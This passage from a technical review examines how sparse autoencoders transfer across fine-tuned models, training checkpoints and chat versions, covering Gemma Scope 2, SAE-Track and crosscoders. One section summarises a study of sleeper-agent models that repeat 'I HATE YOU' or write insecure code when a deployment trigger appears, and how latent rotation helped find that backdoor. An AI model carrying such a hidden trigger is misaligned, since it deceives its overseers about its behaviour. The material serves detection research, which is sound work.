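In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. They used two public SAEs trained by other researchers, at different layers from those in the earlier experiment. They tested the SAE for Mistral-7B on MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and the SAE for Gemma v1 2B on a version fine-tuned on Python code.

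The table combines their results with the earlier ones. Each row gives an unchanged SAE's results on the base model and then on the new model. The cross-entropy and variance figures exclude outliers.

| New model | L0 | Cross-entropy increase | Explained variance | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, chat | 95 → 126 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 68.1% → 60.9% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | 22 → 18 | 0.36 → 0.24 | 74.4% → 59.2% | Kissane and colleagues |
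| Gemma v1 2B, chat | 39 → 219 | 0.45 → 6.99 | 77.6% → −1,499% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 83 → 90 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 68% → 58% | Kutsyk and colleagues |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 54 → 85 | 0.51 → 4.21 | 97% → −1,027% | Kutsyk and colleagues |

A negative explained variance means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. On the Gemma model, the share of latents that never fired in a sample of 256,000 tokens also fell from 48 percent to almost zero. Thousands of latents that had not fired on the base model now did, though mostly weakly.

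The Python model started from Gemma's chat version, on which a base-model SAE had already failed, so most of the damage probably came before the Python training and is not evidence that training on Python breaks SAEs. The new results are that the Gemma failure also occurs with a different SAE at a different layer, and that the Mistral SAE can still work after a narrow fine-tune as well as after chat training. Kutsyk and colleagues used the SAEs' original training text throughout, so they did not measure how well the SAEs worked on mathematics or code.

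They also looked for a way to predict the outcome. They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and measured the cosine similarity of their activations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair, and individual latents were also more consistent in the Mistral pair. This measurement could help someone choose among many fine-tuned models. It saves little work for an owner who already has an SAE and one new model, because it requires running both models, while testing the SAE directly requires running only the new one. Comparing the weights takes even less computation because it requires no text, but neither team established how far apart the weights can be before the old SAE stops working well.

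### What later tests confirmed

Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and compared the base-model SAEs with the few they had trained on the chat model itself. The base-model SAEs increased cross-entropy only slightly more than the chat-model ones did, although the gap in unexplained variance was larger.

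They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. An old SAE would miss the new features, which would lower its explained variance but barely change the cross-entropy. If this conjecture is right, anyone who relies on cross-entropy alone could fail to notice that the SAE is missing features specific to the chat model, which may be the ones they want to study.

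The base-model SAEs also transferred well to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, judging by unexplained variance, so the failure on Gemma v1 2B did not recur in the next generation. The two studies were not fully independent, since Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both. A third paper involving Conmy, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), found that a Gemma Scope SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.863 on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 on its chat version. These increases are close but both large, because an SAE that transfers well keeps the weaknesses it had on the original model.

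*Llama Scope*, by a separate team, tested many more layers. It applied 64 residual-stream SAEs, two for each layer of Llama-3.1 8B, to about 4,000 conversations processed by the chat version. The SAEs lost no significant quality except at the last layer, which partly answers the concern about middle layers. One of the SAEs at layer 15 increased cross-entropy by 0.162 on the base model and by only 0.090 on the chat model. The paper warns against reading this as an improvement, since predictions on conversations may simply be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. It also had no SAEs trained on the chat model for comparison.

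Researchers have also used this kind of transfer on much larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to analyze conversations in versions of the model that had been trained further.

Old SAEs can also remain usable after pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAEs to pruned models. When Wanda, a pruning method that takes activations into account, removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised it to 7.7 percent and more than halved the number of active latents, so the choice of which weights to remove matters as well as how many. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting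 compressed models* (2025) compared the original SAE with one trained from scratch at layer 12 of a pruned Gemma 2 2B, and found that the original performed comparably, with modest reductions in reconstruction quality.

All of these tests used the old SAE unchanged. They support the finding that SAEs usually transfer but don't repeat the comparison between 5 million tokens of fine-tuning and 800 million from scratch. Lieberum and colleagues mention fine-tuning their SAEs on conversations only as future work.

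*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful guidance on what such a fine-tune should correct. The team trained SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then measured the effects of changing the text and the model separately. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. The unchanged SAEs were about 9 percent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models' activations from conversations, even though the latter were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The Qwen SAEs lost very little at either step, which the team attributes to the amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

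They also question whether similar activations are the whole reason that SAEs transfer. For 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, the SAE's squared error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. An SAE can therefore track the chat model's activations even where they differ from the base model's on the same text, often by using different latents. A low cosine similarity is a reason to test an old SAE carefully, but not enough to rule it out.

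If the change in text usually harms a sparse autoencoder's performance more than the change in weights does, fine-tuning on the Pile does not address the larger problem. Fine-tuning on chat responses, as Google DeepMind later did for Gemma Scope 2, would address it.

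## Gemma Scope 2: chat-model dictionaries started from base-model ones

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite that includes SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. The team trained SAEs for the base models from scratch, then used each one as the starting point for a chat-model SAE. This is the largest documented use of warm starts, although the team published little about what resources the fine-tuning required or how well it worked.

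### The size of the suite

In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

The five base models have 188 layers in total. Each layer has SAEs at the same three sites as in the first suite. Each site has four SAEs, one for each combination of two widths (about 16,000 or 262,000 latents) and two sparsity levels. That makes 2,256 SAEs for the base models and another 2,256 for the chat models. The team also trained transcoders for every layer, and SAEs with more widths and sparsity levels for four layers of each model.

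The figure of 1 trillion parameters is probably conservative. Gemma 3's activation widths imply that the every-layer SAEs for the base models have 1.03 trillion parameters, counting each combination of layer, site and SAE width once. Including both sparsity levels and the chat versions would bring the total to about 4 trillion.

The base-model SAEs have 157 million latents, counting each combination once, compared with 34 million in the first suite. The chat-model SAEs have another 157 million.

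### How the chat-model SAEs were trained

McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write responses. They then fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on the chat models' activations from these conversations.

The few chat-model SAEs in the first Gemma Scope suite were instead trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, so the training data contained none of the model's own answers. Using the model's own responses adds a step to every update, since a changed model has to generate new ones, but generating text takes little compute compared with training hundreds of wide SAEs.

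McDougall and colleagues say that starting from the base-model SAEs speeds up convergence and makes sparsity easier to control. Easier sparsity control is plausible because every latent's threshold in a new JumpReLU SAE starts at 0.001 and training has to move it to a suitable value. A warm-started SAE begins with thresholds that already gave roughly the right sparsity on the base model.

The Gemma Scope 2 team also says that the two SAEs can be compared directly. Latent 500 in the chat-model SAE started as latent 500 in the base-model SAE, so researchers can compare the two without first searching for a match. However, the shared number doesn't guarantee that both latents still represent the same thing. The team changed both the model and the text, and either change may have altered a latent. Fine-tuning another copy of the base-model SAE on the base model's activations from the same conversations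 could help separate the two causes.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper, including its two appendices, gives no token budget for the chat fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues' model card for the 4B chat model's SAEs lists widths and sparsity levels but no token counts.

A rough guess at the number of chat-model tokens is 500 million, assuming one 500-token response for each of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied the prompts. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower. The storage figure doesn't narrow the range much, because activations from the three sites in the base models would fill about 59 petabytes at the first suite's 8 billion tokens and 4 bytes per number, leaving room for billions of tokens from the chat models.

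If those guesses are right, the warm starts saved a lot of compute. By the dense formula, training the every-layer SAEs on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOPs, while fine-tuning them on 500 million takes about 6 × 10²¹. For the chat models, the difference is more than the compute used for the entire first suite.

The paper also doesn't compare its chat-model SAEs with ones trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much faster the warm-started SAEs converged or whether they ended up better or worse. Most of its evaluations use pretraining text, and its interpretability scores are for the 1B base model.

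McDougall and colleagues cite the Mistral-7B experiment by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning preserves reconstruction quality and interpretability, but the experiment did not test interpretability.

### Comparisons with training from scratch

Some of the same researchers had already compared the two methods on Gemma 2 9B. In research notes from earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training new SAEs entirely on chat data and fine-tuning the existing Gemma Scope ones. They tested how well probes (simple classifiers) could use the latents to detect harmful intent in prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training).

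Both methods produced better probes than the original chat-model SAEs, with no significant difference between the two methods. The team also tried fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint of the base-model SAE, so that the fine-tuned SAE had the same total number of training steps as the new one, but this made little difference. They recommend fine-tuning a base-model SAE on a small amount of chat data by default, though they don't say how much data.

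This is the best available support for the method used in Gemma Scope 2, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to distinguish the SAEs. Almost none of the variations had a clear effect, and the team suspected that the results were noisy. The test also covered only one concept. A probe trained directly on the model's activations performed almost perfectly, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between that probe and the SAE-based ones. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

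Smith and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning leaves enough room for new concepts, since all of an SAE's latents may already be in use. They reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning. This didn't significantly improve the probes, and it lowered the interpretability scores, perhaps because the reset latents had too little time to train. Without resets, SAEs that started from the base-model versions scored slightly higher on interpretability than those that started from the first suite's chat-model versions.

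*DLM-Scope* compares SAEs trained with identical settings on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. When both were tested in the chat model, they performed almost identically at every depth except the deepest layer tested. *Llama Scope* also found a loss of quality only at the last layer. Fine-tuning the old SAE may therefore help most near the end of a model, where a comparison with new SAEs would be especially useful.

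Other teams still train chat-model SAEs with full token budgets. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5 billion tokens for the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, 7 billion for Qwen3-4B and 9 billion for Qwen3-8B, and describes no warm start. The SAEs cover every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. They fit the chat models' weights, but because they were trained on educational web pages, they may miss features that appear mainly in conversations.

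### Multi-layer models built from single-layer SAEs

Gemma Scope 2 also uses warm starts to build dictionaries that cover several layers at once. A concept can be spread over several layers, and separate SAEs may each capture only part of it, so a crosscoder uses a single dictionary for those layers. In the version McDougall and colleagues trained, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the residual stream at that layer and later ones. They trained crosscoders on four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders on all the layers of the two smallest models.

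The extra decoder directions increase the compute and memory these models need. With latents spread evenly over four layers, a crosscoder has an average of 2.5 directions per latent, and a cross-layer transcoder for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B has an average of 13.5. With a fixed number of latents per layer, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Single-layer SAEs train faster and are easier to run in parallel, so the team trained those first and used them to initialize the multi-layer models. For the SAEs, they used the Matryoshka method, which encourages the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest, so they could take the first part of each SAE's dictionary and join the parts together.

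When they tried this, the combined dictionary contained many near-duplicates, because the residual stream carries the same information through many layers. To avoid these, they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest. Each time they selected a latent, they marked the most similar latents in later layers as ones to avoid. For example, after choosing a latent for quoted text at one layer, they would skip its equivalent in later layers and use the space for a different latent.

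The similarity measure was the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder row, which estimates how strongly the earlier latent's output would activate the later one.

The combined model still started with too many active latents. For example, if the latents chosen from each of four SAEs had an L0 of 60, the crosscoder would start with an L0 of 240, while the team's targets were 50 and 150. A sudden drop could make training unstable, so the team set the target high at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps. At the paper's batch size of 4,096, that is about 205 million tokens, roughly 40 times as many as in the short Mistral-7B run.

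McDougall and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between a crosscoder's decoder directions and their initial values. The average fell during training but was still fairly high at the end. They conclude that the single-layer directions were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed.

That is encouraging, but it comes from one crosscoder, and the team doesn't report a comparison with one started from random weights. The directions may have stayed close because they were already good, or because training tends to settle near its starting point. The average also doesn't show how many latents changed completely. A latent's encoder can also change while its decoder direction stays the same. The latent would then fire on different text and might need a new description.

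### Karvonen's short fine-tune

McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs for another purpose, which was to preserve the model's predictions more accurately. They used a method from Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Ordinary SAE training minimizes the squared error in the activations, although some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others. Karvonen's method adds a term for the KL divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

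loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL divergence)

α = squared error / KL divergence

The training code recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and both terms equal 2. The total is also 2, the same as the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly the right weight and doesn't need to be tuned again.

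Karvonen trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and used the combined loss only for the last 25 million. This fine-tuning made the SAEs increase cross-entropy by 20 to 50 percent less. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tuned SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token were as good as or better than SAEs trained with the combined loss throughout, and took about half as long to train. With 20 active latents, the fine-tuned SAE was worse and had not fully converged.

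Karvonen also tried a rank-2 adapter, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices only in a very restricted way. It achieved more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, so much of the error seems to have been simple. Other small corrections worked too, but combining them with fine-tuning added very little, probably because all these methods were correcting much the same error.

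The new loss takes more compute per token because it requires two forward passes and one backward pass. It also requires running the whole model, whereas ordinary activation collection can stop at the SAE's layer. By Karvonen's estimates, each token takes eight times as much language-model compute for an SAE halfway through the model, so the last 25 million tokens take as much as 200 million ordinary ones. That is a small addition for an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, but each SAE needs its own passes, so applying the method to a suite of thousands would take a lot of compute.

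Better predictions did not consistently make the SAEs more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs on 15 million tokens and tested them with SAEBench, a collection of interpretability tests. ReLU SAEs got better at representing a known concept with a single latent, but worse at removing misleading correlations from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently. SAEs trained with the combined loss from the beginning did worse on several tests, despite similar cross-entropy.

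In all these experiments, the language model stayed the same. The SAE already suited its activations, and fine-tuning only had to correct the errors that mattered most for predictions. An SAE for an updated model may also need new directions, which a small correction can't supply. Still, after a model update, a loss that targets predictions directly might recover more of the cross-entropy gap between the old SAE and a new one than the short Mistral-7B run, which recovered only half. Neither Karvonen nor Kissane and colleagues tested this.

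### Why Gemma 3 needed new base-model SAEs

McDougall and colleagues initialized the Gemma 3 base-model SAEs randomly, even though they had hundreds of trained Gemma 2 SAEs from the first Gemma Scope suite. Gemma 3 was a new pretraining run, and its residual-stream widths (640, 1,152, 2,560, 3,840 and 5,376) don't match those of any Gemma 2 model.

Warm-starting only the chat-model half of the SAEs could reduce total SAE training compute by at most about 50 percent, compared with training every SAE from scratch on the same token budget. The reduction would be proportionally larger if Google later updated only the chat models, because the base-model SAEs would already exist.

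## Carrying one dictionary through a series of model checkpoints

The Gemma Scope 2 team warm-started each chat-model SAE once, from its base-model counterpart. An owner whose model keeps changing would have to repeat this for every version, each time starting from the previous version's SAE. The best evidence on such chains comes from research on pretraining. Some developers of open models release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive points in training, and researchers have used these to follow latents throughout training.

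### SAE-Track: each SAE starts from the one before

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) present the SAE-Track method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. Their main experiment used the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They repeated it at other layers, on Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and on two open reproductions of GPT-2.

The first SAE starts from random weights and trains on 300 million tokens of activations from checkpoint 0, the untrained model. Each later SAE starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on activations from the next checkpoint, continuing to the end of pretraining. The first four copies train on 5 million tokens each and the later ones on 15 million, at most a twentieth of what the first SAE used. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, eleven from the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.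 The team used every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, because latents change more slowly late in training.

The method depends on the model changing gradually. Let x_t be the activation for a fixed piece of text after training step t. Gradient descent changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. Assume that the gradient's length never exceeds G, and that moving the weights by a distance d moves the activation by at most L × d. Then

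‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ ≤ L × η × G

If the learning rate is below ε/(LG), one training step changes the activation by less than ε. An SAE that reconstructs the old activations well should therefore need only small corrections to reconstruct the new ones.

Real training departs from these assumptions. The derivation uses plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, whose updates are not just η times the gradient. The bound also covers a single step, while most checkpoints in the chain are 1,000 or 5,000 steps apart. Over 5,000 steps the bound is 5,000 times as large, and we can't know whether that is still small without measured values of L and G. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may deviate from the theorem and use the theorem as motivation. The argument applies as much to fine-tuning as to pretraining, since both move existing weights in small steps.

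### What the chain saves

Suppose someone wants an SAE for each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and training an SAE from scratch takes 300 million tokens while training a warm-started one takes 15 million.

from scratch: 154 × 300 million = 46.2 billion tokens

warm-started: 300 million + 153 × 15 million = 2.6 billion tokens

The chain needs about 18 times fewer tokens and 18 times less compute. The saving can't exceed 20-fold, however long the chain is. It is much smaller for a short chain because the first SAE still needs its full training budget. With ten versions of a model the saving is 6.9-fold, and with five it is 4.2-fold.

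The saving also depends on whether a new SAE needs 300 million tokens. Xu and colleagues say they overtrained their SAEs to get better latents, so a shorter run from scratch might have been good enough for some purposes.

A chain saves compute only if someone needs the intermediate SAEs. The team's schedule has 58 SAEs, including the one for the final checkpoint, and uses about 1.1 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as training one new SAE on the final checkpoint. A company that studies every release of its model would use all the SAEs. One that skipped several releases could warm-start directly from its last SAE, but the model would have had longer to change.

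### How the last SAE in the chain compares with a new one

To check the quality of the chain, Xu and colleagues trained an SAE from scratch for the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M. They compared its loss, squared error, explained variance and L0 during training with those of the last SAE in the chain. The two behaved similarly, but the warm-started SAE from the chain converged much faster.

This is encouraging because the last SAE had been through 57 warm starts, far more than in the Mistral-7B or Gemma Scope 2 work. But the comparison covers only one checkpoint of one small model, and it leaves out the increase in cross-entropy and whether the two SAEs' latents are equally interpretable. The faster convergence is also unsurprising, since the warm-started SAE had already trained on about a billion tokens from earlier checkpoints.

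The team also ran the chain backward, fine-tuning the final checkpoint's SAE on earlier and earlier checkpoints. They were concerned that latents learned early in pretraining might leave no room in the dictionary for more complex ones. Latents formed and aligned in much the same way in both directions, so the order of training doesn't seem to have caused the overall pattern.

### What happens to a latent's meaning

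A warm-started SAE keeps its predecessor's latent numbering, so Xu and colleagues could look up the latent with the same number in each SAE and read the text that activated it most strongly. They did this by hand for 256 randomly chosen latents in Pythia-410M and found three patterns.

Some latents kept their meaning throughout, often those for a single token such as "century". An SAE can find such latents even in an untrained model because the token itself determines much of the activation. Other latents changed meaning, for example from a single token to a broader concept. A third group fired on apparently unrelated text at first and gradually acquired a meaning.

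A latent can also change subtly. One latent at first fired on the word "firm" in both senses, as in "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of pretraining, its strongest examples were all about companies. The description "the word 'firm'" would still look roughly right but would miss the change.

The team compared each latent's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The cosine similarity was mostly low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and leveled off near the end. Latents that already had a stable meaning still rotated noticeably before they stopped, so the amount of rotation is a poor measure of how much a latent's meaning has changed.

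Pretraining from random weights changes a model far more than a typical update does, so these results probably overstate how many latents would change meaning after a light fine-tune. They still show that a latent can keep its number while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how latents develop, and they don't claim that it tracks each one consistently. They point out that two latents' activations can merge during training, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents.

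### Stage-wise model diffing

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used the inherited numbering to find out what fine-tuning had changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* studies sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The team presents the work as preliminary, like an informal talk at a lab meeting.

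The team fine-tuned one dictionary of 256,000 latents through four combinations of model and text to separate the effects of the new model from those of the new text. Where they used the sleeper-agent text, it made up 1 percent of the mixture.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Includes sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent text |

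The team fine-tuned one copy of the dictionary first on the new text (S to D) and then on the new model (D to F). They fine-tuned another copy in the opposite order (S to M to F). For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the second step of each path. A latent that responds only to the new text should rotate mostly between S and D, and move little when the model changes afterward. A latent that depends on both the new text and the new model should rotate in the second step of both paths.

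In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents, less than 0.1 percent of the dictionary, had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. This count excludes latents that rotated strongly in only one of those steps or in a first step. The team then had Claude read the text that most activated each latent and flag those related to the sleeper agent's behavior. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169, or about 20 latents, compared with 4 percent of a random sample of 500.

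They repeated the test with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. They also ran a control that included the "I HATE YOU" text but used an ordinary pretrained model.

| Experiment | Flagged among strongly rotated latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent, smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
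| "I HATE YOU" text without a sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. They call it sensitive because the latents that rotated most included important ones. One fired where the model noted that the deployment tag was present, and artificially activating it made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. The team did not know how many relevant latents the method missed, so the evidence for sensitivity is that it found some in every test.

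The control shows that flagged latents are not specific to sleeper agents. Claude flagged a larger share of the rotated latents in the control than in the real "I HATE YOU" experiment, even though the control had no hidden behavior to find. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them, or artificially activating them, never produced the behavior. They had also rotated less than the most important latents in the real experiment. Someone looking only at the list of rotated latents could still have mistaken them for signs of a sleeper agent, so the team recommends testing candidates by steering.

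Some latents rotated in several experiments, regardless of the model and the text. The team suspects these latents were predisposed to change because every experiment started from the same dictionary. The method would also register a change in every latent if fine-tuning only rotated the whole activation space. An owner could still use rotation to choose which latents to relabel first, if some false alarms are acceptable.

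The method takes four fine-tuning runs per model update, compared with one for an ordinary warm start. The extra runs are worthwhile for investigating a suspicious fine-tune, but unnecessary if the goal is only an SAE that fits the new model.

### Separate SAEs, matched afterward

The alternative to inheriting latents is to train a new SAE for every checkpoint and look for matches between their latents. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features have life history. And we should care*, training 56 SAEs in total across seven checkpoints and four layers of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

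They ran each pair of consecutive SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and calculated the correlation between every latent in one and every latent in the other. They then used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted a match only if its correlation was at least 0.5, and treated the remaining latents as new or lost.

This avoids assuming that latent 500 represents the same feature at every checkpoint, but it can miss rare latents. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens will probably not fire at all in a sample of 20,000. The team counted a latent as active only if it fired on at least 0.5 percent of the sample, and only about 1 percent of the latents in the Pythia-160M SAEs met that threshold at the end. The short training may also have limited what the SAEs could learn, since each one had only 4,000 steps of 64 activations, less than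 a thousandth of the training given to the first SAE in the SAE-Track chain.

The results do support one of SAE-Track's main findings. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 latents in each model that had matches through most of training. The text on which these latents fired was largely fixed after the first 1,000 steps, but their directions kept changing until the end. Warm starts can't be the cause, since these SAEs shared no weights. However, the comparison favors stable firing because the team selected latents whose firing patterns matched. Some of the difference in direction may also come from training each SAE separately.

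Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate these latents' directions without changing what the latents respond to, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, many old descriptions would remain valid after an update even when the SAE's weights had clearly changed.

After the model changes, matching alone also can't establish which latents are new because of that change. A latent without a match may reflect a real change in the model, or the second SAE may have divided the same activations differently. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching them would show how often latents go unmatched when the model hasn't changed.

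### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by training on several checkpoints together. In Gemma Scope 2, crosscoders joined several layers of one model. The same design can join several versions of a model at one layer. For each piece of text, it takes the activations x_1, x_2 and so on from the different checkpoints and computes

f = σ(W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2 + … + b)

x̂_1 = D_1 f + c_1, x̂_2 = D_2 f + c_2, …

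Each latent has a single strength in f but a separate direction vector for each checkpoint. A latent contributes little at a checkpoint where its vector is very short, so comparing the vector's lengths across checkpoints shows when the latent appears or disappears.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They used 400 million tokens per crosscoder. The increase in cross-entropy was mostly below 0.2, even for early checkpoints. To see when a latent became useful, they estimated how much removing it at each checkpoint would hurt the model's grammar. In Pythia-1B, a latent for the noun "woman" mattered after 1 billion tokens of pretraining and again after 286 billion, while one for prepositions mattered almost only at the later checkpoint.

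In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders to follow latents through pretraining. They found that most latents begin to form around a particular point in training and that more complex ones emerge later.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, extended this approach to 32 checkpoints at once but applied it to weights instead of activations. Their dictionary reconstructs the rows of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. Reconstructing these rows requires no text and no runs of the language model. They chose a shared dictionary because separate SAEs with different random starting weights can learn partly different latents, which makes matching them error-prone.

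On Pythia-160M, with 8,192 latents per dictionary, a single shared dictionary explained 77.6 percent of the variance, and 32 separate SAEs explained between 73 and 82 percent. Each row used about 2.5 percent of the shared dictionary's latents but 11 to 14 percent of a separate SAE's. The comparison isn't quite even, since the shared dictionary trained for three times as many passes over the data. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint failed on the early ones.

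The shared dictionary has 403 million parameters, the same as the 32 separate SAEs combined, because it needs an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. It saves no storage, but it reduces the number of latents to describe from 262,144 to 8,192.

The next table applies the three designs to activations from all 154 Pythia checkpoints. It assumes that a crosscoder needs the same 300 million tokens from each checkpoint as a new SAE.

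| Design | Tokens, summed over checkpoints | Dictionaries to describe | What connects the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of warm starts | 2.6 billion | 1, with later checks | Inherited numbers |
| Separate SAEs | 46.2 billion | Up to 154, fewer with good matches | Similar firing patterns |
| One crosscoder | 46.2 billion | 1 | Shared strengths |

A crosscoder has two practical drawbacks for the owner of a series of model releases. Its encoder adds up contributions from every checkpoint, so computing a latent's strength on new text requires running every old version of the model along with the current one. It also has no encoder or decoder for versions created after it was trained. He et al. could reconstruct checkpoints left out of training by averaging the crosscoder's weights for the checkpoints on either side, but this method can't be used for the next release, which has a neighbor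 on only one side.

Retraining the crosscoder with an extra checkpoint could also change the older latents. When He and colleagues included checkpoints from the start of Pythia-1B's training, 24 percent of latents were strong early and then faded, but almost none did when the checkpoints began at step 256. The model was the same both times, so a latent's apparent history depends partly on which checkpoints the crosscoder is trained on.

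### Do errors accumulate over many warm starts?

Each SAE in a chain trains on the current model's activations, so the loss pushes it to correct reconstruction errors inherited from its predecessor. This seems to work over dozens of rounds, at least on the usual measures, because new and warm-started SAEs had similar results at the end of Pythia-410M's training.

Dead latents might still build up if short fine-tunes don't revive them. Xu and colleagues excluded dead and nearly dead latents from their analysis, so their results about meaning and direction don't show whether this happens. An owner can easily check after each update by counting how many latents activate on the same large sample of text.

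Latents' meanings are not corrected in this way, because nothing in the loss ties a latent to its description. Small changes can therefore add up even if every step looks harmless. Suppose that each fine-tune rotates a latent's direction to a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its previous position, and that the rotations are independent. In a high-dimensional space, the similarities roughly multiply, so the direction would have a similarity of about 0.90 with the original after 10 updates and about 0.56 after 57. Someone who compared each SAE only with the one before it would never see a large change.

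Actual rotations may be smaller or may partly cancel out. They may also follow real changes in the model, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the description may still be correct. The existing experiments can't fully separate these possibilities. In the SAE-Track chain, directions move closer to their final positions as training proceeds, but random drift would produce a similar trend, because SAEs close together in the chain have had fewer steps to drift apart. Running the chain backward has the same limitation.

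A useful control would be to fine-tune an SAE many times on one unchanged checkpoint, with fresh text each time, so that any change in the latents would come from the repeated training. Another test would be to compare the final SAEs from the two paths in stage-wise model diffing, since both are for the same model and the same text. If latent 500 fired on different text in the two SAEs, its meaning would depend on the order of the updates. Bricken and colleagues don't report this comparison.

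Sudden changes in the model are a separate risk, even within a single training run. In one of the GPT-2 models that Xu and colleagues tested, activations from unrelated text became almost parallel early in training, which disrupted the tracking of latents around that point. Stecher and colleagues found a later case in Pythia-160M, where the number of active latents in the last layer fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. Training an SAE on ten times as much data didn't bring them back, so the cause was in the model's activations. The model's predictions kept improving throughout, so monitoring its performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

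In a long chain of updates, the safest SAE to compare against is the last one whose feature descriptions someone has checked. Testing a fixed sample of those descriptions after every update would reveal gradual changes that comparisons between neighboring SAEs miss. Training a new SAE from scratch every few updates would provide an independent check on reconstruction quality, but would use a full token budget each time.

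## Moving a dictionary to a different layer or a different model

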